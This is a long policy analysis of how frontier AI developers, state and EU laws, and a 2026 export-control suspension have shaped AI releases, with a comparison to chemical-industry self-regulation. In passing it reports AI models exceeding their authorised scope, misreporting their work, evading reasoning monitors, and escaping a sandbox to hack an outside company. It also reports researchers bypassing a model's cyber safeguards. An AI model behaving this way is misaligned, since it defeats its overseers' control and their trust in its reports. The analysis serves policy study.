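OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyber risk on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. It gave access first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The rating therefore affected which functions people could use far more than the launch date.

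Anthropic had been stricter with Mythos in April, releasing it only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and those organisations could use it to fix their own. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up. The lost sales may have been smaller than they seem, because customers already wanted more computing power than Anthropic could supply, so chips that did not run Mythos for the public could run other models for paying customers.

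GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that a company finished and then scrapped. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These safety problems are also defects in a business product, since a bank that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. OpenAI could have cancelled the release to protect its reputation, even without a safety framework.

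OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the October date, depending on which day OpenAI had meant. It did not clearly solve the problem of misreporting. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI did not compare it with the cancelled GPT-6.1, so it may still be a large improvement on that model.

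OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 as Critical for cyber risk, and as High for the ability to improve AI systems, the first time it had released a model with that rating. It said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Neither rating prevented the model's release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for dangerous abilities, and the company judges whether those safeguards are sufficient.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the older frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models and paid less attention to what happens while a company builds them, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The incidents of 2026 mostly happened during training and testing. Before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the run is safe enough. It also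 began rewriting its whole framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November decisions are harder to attribute to an accident or a defective product. The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not far enough along by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay or the staff transfers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

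Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. That delay restricts its own research, whereas a pause on public releases alone would let its engineers keep working with the new models.

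*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

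The financial cost is hard to estimate. At the spending rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use costs about $1.4 billion. That much would have been wasted if all the chips had stood idle, but Anthropic could use them for other research or for customers. The larger cost would come later, if the next model arrives six weeks late and customers have gone elsewhere. Only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was. Large projects often slip for ordinary reasons, and an outsider cannot tell how much of this delay would have happened anyway.

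Still, Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence that a frontier developer will accept a delay without an accident forcing it to. It is weak evidence that written promises to pause work, because Anthropic had dropped its own promise nine months earlier. Amodei said the company had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and did not say that its policy required the delay. Safety frameworks may have helped indirectly, because a company that regularly tests its models for dangerous abilities learns sooner when they need stronger security than it has.

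### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety by law

In the same essay, Amodei announced a waiting period and said he wants Congress to impose one of a different length. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps create the next one.

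Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" for research on making future models more capable, although it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The obvious explanation for the difference is competition. If only Anthropic waits, its rivals can gain ground by using their newest models straight away, which they couldn't do if everyone had to wait. On this view, Anthropic thinks it can wait 14 days by itself without falling too far behind, and would accept another 46 to 76 days if its competitors had to do the same.

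However, a wait delays research by much less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 20% faster, they do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would in 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back by 2.3 days.

| How much faster research is with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
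|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI doesn't show that the last row of the table is plausible. The estimate covers all the help that AI gives, while the table uses only the extra help from one new model compared with the one before, which is probably a good deal smaller.

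On these figures, the time lost by acting alone cannot easily explain the whole gap. Anthropic had just delayed its next model by at least 42 days without any promise from its rivals, which is longer than every setback in the table except the last. A company willing to accept that delay alone could presumably have accepted a 60-day wait that set it back 10 or 20 days. The comparison is imperfect because the delay happened once, while the wait will apply to every frontier model. Small setbacks would also add up if new models arrived every few months and each one sped up work on the next.

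The two waits may not cover the same models either. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the legal wait as applying before a company uses a *much* more capable model to develop its successor, while Anthropic's applies to any model that advances the frontier. Suppose a company trains five models that advance the frontier in a year, and only one is much more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic's rule would then require a total wait of 70 days and the law would require 60 to 90, which would close most of the gap between them.

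There are also less flattering explanations. Companies often need a week or two to test and install a new model before their researchers can rely on it. If Anthropic already took that long, the 14-day rule changes nothing. Amodei may also have asked for 90 days because he expects Congress to settle for less, and he loses nothing by requesting a long wait in a law that may never pass.

The short wait may instead be a trial. Anthropic calls it experimental and says it may lengthen the wait, and Amodei argues that even a brief delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. An outside agency would also need more time to examine a model than the engineers who built it would, which is a good reason to make a legally required wait longer even if competition played no part.

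Anthropic's next steps should help distinguish these explanations. If it extends the wait only after OpenAI or Google adopts one, the disadvantage of acting alone was probably the main obstacle. If it moves to 30 or 60 days while its rivals do nothing, 14 days was probably a cautious start. For now, the gap of 46 to 76 days is best treated as an upper limit on how much longer a binding rule might make Anthropic wait, and the actual increase could be close to zero.

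### Calls for binding law

Besides a waiting period, Amodei's outline for a federal law includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier development. According to Diario TI, the proposal would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. The last condition is a concession, because companies usually want regulation to include such a safe harbour.

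OpenAI agrees that careful companies need protection from careless ones, but on 30 November it proposed a different remedy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

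The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal gives governments no specific role. Diario TI notes, citing The Next Web, that the proposal does not settle who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold.

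In September, OpenAI's Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety rules, but he said companies should not wait for it or for an exemption from competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. His colleague Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards existed. Pachocki published this three days after OpenAI released Astra, as Constantin notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Altman was less hopeful in private, telling staff that some developers might not agree to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

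Voluntary action by one developer can influence its rivals, although by definition it cannot bind them. According to Amodei, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become much more interested in it. Access for outside evaluators is a recent example of influence on a rival. In September, Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz argues that neither company has fully delivered, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

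This kind of influence seems to work best for practices that attract staff or customers and don't delay products. But when one developer slows down, a rival gains by not doing the same. The race model in which one careful team's chance of winning fell from 20% to about 7% describes this problem, although a six-week delay is much milder than that team's permanent handicap.

OpenAI's complaint also combines two problems that call for different laws. If developers are willing to be careful but cannot see whether others are, requiring them to disclose pauses, tests and security standards might be enough. If they would exploit a rival's pause, disclosure would only help them do so, and a common limit would need a penalty to enforce it. Google's and OpenAI's November releases fit the second problem, but both companies had presumably planned them before they knew of Anthropic's delay.

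Executives risk little by asking for regulation when none is likely. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that when Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace in September, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's November proposal is better evidence that he wants regulation, because it was far more specific and he made it after an election that had improved the chances of a law. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the theory that companies make voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. OpenAI's plan for standards agreed among developers fits that theory more closely. Critics charge that Amodei wants rules that only large companies can afford, which would be another reason for him to seek a law.

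An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the same problem would remain between countries. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait set American companies back by 15 to 45 days each generation, and China did not slow down, a six-month lead would last 4 to 12 generations. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China while negotiating with it on safety, so the waiting period he wants from Congress depends partly on policies that also slow Chinese developers.

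## How developers have responded to binding AI laws

Amodei's proposed law would let an agency or a licensed tester stop a model's release. Most AI laws that governments have passed require much less. Developers must explain how they handle risk and report certain accidents, but they can largely choose their own safeguards. The clearest case of a government halting a release, the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was based on export-control law rather than an AI law.

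### The four laws

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
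| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
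| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the state laws as converging on published safety frameworks. According to Brookings, another think tank, a large developer's framework in California must cover the standards the developer follows, independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. The developer must review the framework every year.

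A developer also publishes a report with each new or substantially changed model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers add a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and the role of any outside evaluators, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). They must also send the state a summary of risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A rule that applied only to public releases would not cover this internal use.

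None of these duties sets a required level of safety. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately. But once it has published a framework, the attorney general can fine it for breaking the rules it set for itself, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

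SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went much further. According to a later California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training began, be able to shut a model down, and maintain reasonable safeguards subject to outside audit. It could have affected when companies trained models as well as when they released them.

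The EU's AI Act falls between the two California bills in what it requires. Providers of the most advanced models must describe and reduce large-scale risks, but the Act does not specify how low those risks must be.

### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, three weeks before the EU AI Act's obligations for model developers took effect, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

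A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, share it with the Commission's AI Office, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This closely resembles the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, except that a regulator can now demand the documents and fine the company for breaching the underlying legal duty.

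Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and the Act requires it to take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission can still fine signatories, so the code is not a complete safe harbour.

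Signing the code has had no clear effect so far. Meta refused to sign and improved its grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while xAI signed the safety chapter and received a lower grade. Two companies are too few to judge the code by, and the grades came out before the Commission could fine anyone. Still, xAI's case suggests that signing does not guarantee better visible practice.

Comparing safety frameworks before and after the EU's duties began doesn't isolate the AI Act's effect either. Many companies published theirs six months before those duties began, to meet the Seoul deadline. But the Act had been law since August 2024, so those companies knew the EU would soon expect something similar. Some of the apparent effect of the Seoul commitments may therefore be due to the Act.

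The Commission's first known enforcement steps were its requests for information in August 2026 and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. These could matter because the Act allows fines for misleading answers, but they don't yet show that any company changed a training plan or a release.

### Delays in Europe under other laws

Companies have delayed several AI products in Europe. The best-known delays involved laws other than the AI Act, although people often cite such delays as evidence against the Act.

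| Product | What happened | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's regulator blocked it for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard | Google postponed its EU launch in June 2023 and went ahead in July | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them from the EU | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and launched on EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Competition |

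Meta's complaint in 2024 was about using Europeans' data to train models, and Apple objected to rules that make the largest technology companies open their products to competitors, so a weaker AI Act would not have solved either problem.

All four decisions came before the Act's duties on models took effect. Companies may have been more hesitant because they expected those duties, but the duties themselves could not have caused the delays. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect. This was only one launch, and it came a year before the Commission could impose fines, but it shows that the duties did not automatically keep a frontier model out of Europe.

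### California's first year

SB 53 mostly made existing practice compulsory. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it "codifies these voluntary commitments" in order to create a level playing field.

SB 53 still led to some new documents. In December 2025, days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. The law did not prevent the company from weakening that policy two months later. A company can also change a framework that the law does cover, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

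The law can punish a company for secretly breaking its current framework, but it lets the company weaken that framework openly. This limits John Bailey's argument that mandated transparency holds developers to their commitments.

The first alleged violation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cyber risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

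OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

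A regulator would therefore have to interpret an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI wrote and judge an ability that OpenAI cannot measure directly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute began after the launch, so it did not delay the model, but it gave OpenAI a reason to word its next framework more clearly. The clearer wording could be stricter or looser.

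### Incidents the law did not cover

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The hack had seemed, however, to be the kind of event the reporting requirement was meant to cover.

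KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the state did not require OpenAI to report the hack. The law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, and it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. In 2025, WilmerHale had described the reporting duty more broadly, as including behaviour that materially risks a loss of control, so a company following that summary might have reported the hack.

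OpenAI disclosed the hack itself, chose which outsiders could investigate, and set the limits of their work. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. A legally required audit could have given the state some say over those limits.

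Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies do report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the state will publish only yearly summaries that combine the reports and remove names. The first is due in January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

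*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex complaint fits that description, since it came from a watchdog reading OpenAI's published documents.

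Supporters of SB 53 would say that slowing releases was never its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that governments can write better laws later. On that view, a report can be useful even if it doesn't delay a release. But the most informative public evidence of 2026, on the Hugging Face hack, came from a company that chose to publish it, and a competitor that kept quiet about a similar accident would have looked safer.

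The hack increased the pressure for a stronger law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules by 16 November on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, an emergency "kill switch", and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

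OpenAI also asked for a stricter SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could break into another company's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had announced its own expensive monitoring system only days before, so the new duty would have cost it little extra, while competitors without such a system would have had to pay for one. The proposal may still be good, but it does not show that OpenAI would welcome a rule that slowed its own work.

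### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

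A government order caused the suspension but did not ban the models outright. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require Anthropic to get a licence before sharing the models with foreigners. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, argued that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down completely, because a user's email and internet address do not reveal nationality.

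The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Most of the public account of why the government issued the order comes from Anthropic, because the government had not published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

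On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the Commerce Secretary's words (Fortune, 2026). The order had also affected internal deployment until then, and the government's letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model again, according to Tech Policy Press. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

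This case is much better evidence than most that compulsion changed what a developer did, because the government had apparently tried persuasion too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic withdrew the model only after the order and would almost certainly have kept selling it otherwise, so nearly all of the 18 days can count as the effect of compulsion.

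The order also changed Anthropic's safety work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests by mistake. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, assign staff to joint research and set aside a significant but unspecified amount of computing power for government work. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the order cannot explain that increase.

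It is less certain how much danger the order prevented. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the public lost a useful model for 18 days over a minor weakness. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering their defensive work. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, and outsiders cannot compare its account with the government's evidence.

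The promises that ended the suspension were formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its newest models were under an order. The Commerce Department cited several of them when it lifted the controls, including a promise to work with the government on how to release future models. This looks like the bargains in the regulatory-threat models, except that the government had already carried out its threat. The deal did not require Anthropic to invest less in capability.

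Critics objected to how the government made the decision. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's point that the order was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic said it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear, fair process based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Such an order can stop a release, but developers will struggle to invest in meeting a standard they learn about three days after launch.

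### What compliance costs

The most widely cited official cost estimate for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, not frontier models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000–7,000 of compliance work and €3,000–7,500 of verification, which together come to about 5–9% of the system's cost. Applying the same percentage to a $1 billion training run would overstate the cost, at $50–90 million, because the time needed to write a report on a model does not rise in proportion to the model's cost.

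A rough estimate for a frontier developer has to start from the work involved. The assumptions below are deliberately generous. The total covers disclosure, an Illinois-style audit and the extra testing that the EU's rules encourage.

| Work | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 20 staff at $500,000 each | $10 million |
| Independent audit | 20 auditors for six months, at a yearly rate of $500,000 each | $5 million |
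| Extra testing, including outside evaluators | Five models at $10 million each | $50 million |
| Total | | $65 million |

Compliance would cost an estimated $13 million per model, or 1.3% of a $1 billion training run. Amodei said in 2024 that some runs then under way cost about that much. The estimate is also about 0.5% of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use, which ran at an annual rate of at least $11.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if the estimate is five times too low, compliance would cost less than 3% of that spending.

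Differing state rules could raise compliance costs. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation notes that a Michigan bill would define covered companies by spending rather than computing power, and warns that five or ten more definitions would make compliance much harder. If ten states each required a developer to repeat all $10 million of disclosure work, the extra $100 million would still be less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on research computing each year. A company with $500 million in revenue would find it much harder to pay, which is one argument for scaling requirements to company size.

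Delays could cost developers more than paperwork. If a rule left a tenth of Anthropic's research chips idle for a month, the wasted computing would cost about $99 million, more than the entire $65 million estimate. The loss would be smaller if the company could use the chips for other work, and larger if customers left before the delayed model arrived. An estimate that counts only lawyers and auditors could therefore miss much of the cost of a law that can postpone training.

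The fines differ even more than the duties do. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would pay for about 44 minutes of research computing at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. The EU could fine a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue up to $900 million, enough for about 27 days at the same rate. A developer that cares only about money would have far more reason to avoid the EU fine, if it thinks the Commission would impose one.

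### Whether mandates have deterred investment

CSIS says the federal government worries that too much regulation will discourage AI development. Mandates could deter investment by raising the cost of each model, delaying its revenue, or making investors fear that a government will block it. If the effect is large enough, companies might train fewer models or move to places with weaker laws.

Disclosure costs have not visibly reduced frontier investment so far. Anthropic's estimated spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The EU's duties and California's law both took effect between those periods. Spending might have grown faster without them, but the estimated cost of compliance is far too small to suggest a large loss, and the chip shortage would have limited extra spending.

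The Fable suspension is a better test of whether investors fear a blocked release. In July, Bove warned that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could interfere with its share offering. The suspension did not keep investors away from the record offering in November, though they may have paid less than they would have otherwise.

This record is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter laws. A developer can publish a framework without changing its training schedule, whereas a duty to prove that a model is safe could delay a training run for months. If the safety standard were hard to meet, a company might reasonably spend less on capability, which is what some supporters of regulation want. SB 1047 might have provided evidence of how developers respond to stricter requirements if Newsom had signed it.

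Uncertainty may deter investment more than a clear rule does. After the suspension, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and for a durable process governing the release of powerful models. Such a company has already faced government intervention without a clear standard, so a predictable mandate could make its investments less risky. The same mandate could discourage investment by a developer that expects to fail the standard, or by one that doubts the government would intervene without a mandate.

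## Studies of voluntary safety and environmental programmes in other industries

Older industries offer better evidence on voluntary programmes than AI does, because AI companies' pledges are only about three years old and almost all comparable companies joined them. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and carmakers have all promised to be cleaner or safer than the law required. Chemical firms had to report their pollution to the government whether or not they joined a programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

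### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

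The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out, but not what results they had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

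King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories have had to report emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their data run from 1987 to 1996 and cover 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic substances counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

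The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership made companies cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them dirtier.

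The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, so the members' share of that fall does not prove that the programme succeeded. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care helped to improve non-members' performance, but a comparison of members with non-members would count that improvement against the programme.

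Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care. They looked for instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise affect the pollution of the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to cut some pollution anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed it to clean up. Changes at plants like the one in Louisiana are therefore better evidence of what membership does.

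"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" (2013) found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

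The method fails if plants in the same firm learn from each other, for example if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and copied it in Louisiana. But such learning would make membership look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a rise in pollution. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The published version estimates a 15.1% rise in pollution relative to plant size. In the earlier version, which used fewer plants, most estimates showed no average effect on pollution per worker, and several showed rises of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per worker.

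King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution by easing outside pressure on companies. Once every member could display the same label, outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. A member could also cite its participation in court as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Companies therefore had less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

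AI safety frameworks have a lot in common with these codes. Developers choose their own thresholds, mostly judge their own compliance, and have no association that could expel them. The frameworks could also plausibly serve as a smoke screen, because a company can point to its framework whether or not the framework restricts it. AI has only a handful of leading developers, compared with 130 to 160 chemical companies in Responsible Care, so each can watch the others more closely. But AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Without that compulsory register, researchers studying Responsible Care would have had to rely on the members' own progress reports.

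### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used instruments to account for firms' choice to join, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

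The large gap between the two methods' results makes the 69.3% figure hard to rely on, but both results show fewer accidents. Companies have stronger reasons of their own to prevent an explosion than to reduce routine emissions. An explosion can kill employees, stop production and bring lawsuits, while the harm from legal emissions falls mostly on other people. Companies therefore have good reason to follow other members' advice on avoiding explosions, even if nobody checks whether they do.

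The accident results may be a better guide to AI security than to AI investment. A developer that lets its models break into another company's systems faces investigations and angry customers, so it could benefit from a shared code on containing models. Promising to train more slowly, however, would mean giving up revenue for other people's benefit, which is closer to a chemical plant cutting emissions it is allowed to make.

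Responsible Care later added the outside checks its critics wanted. The association announced them in 2002, launched them in 2005 and required every member to pass by the end of 2007. Independent auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

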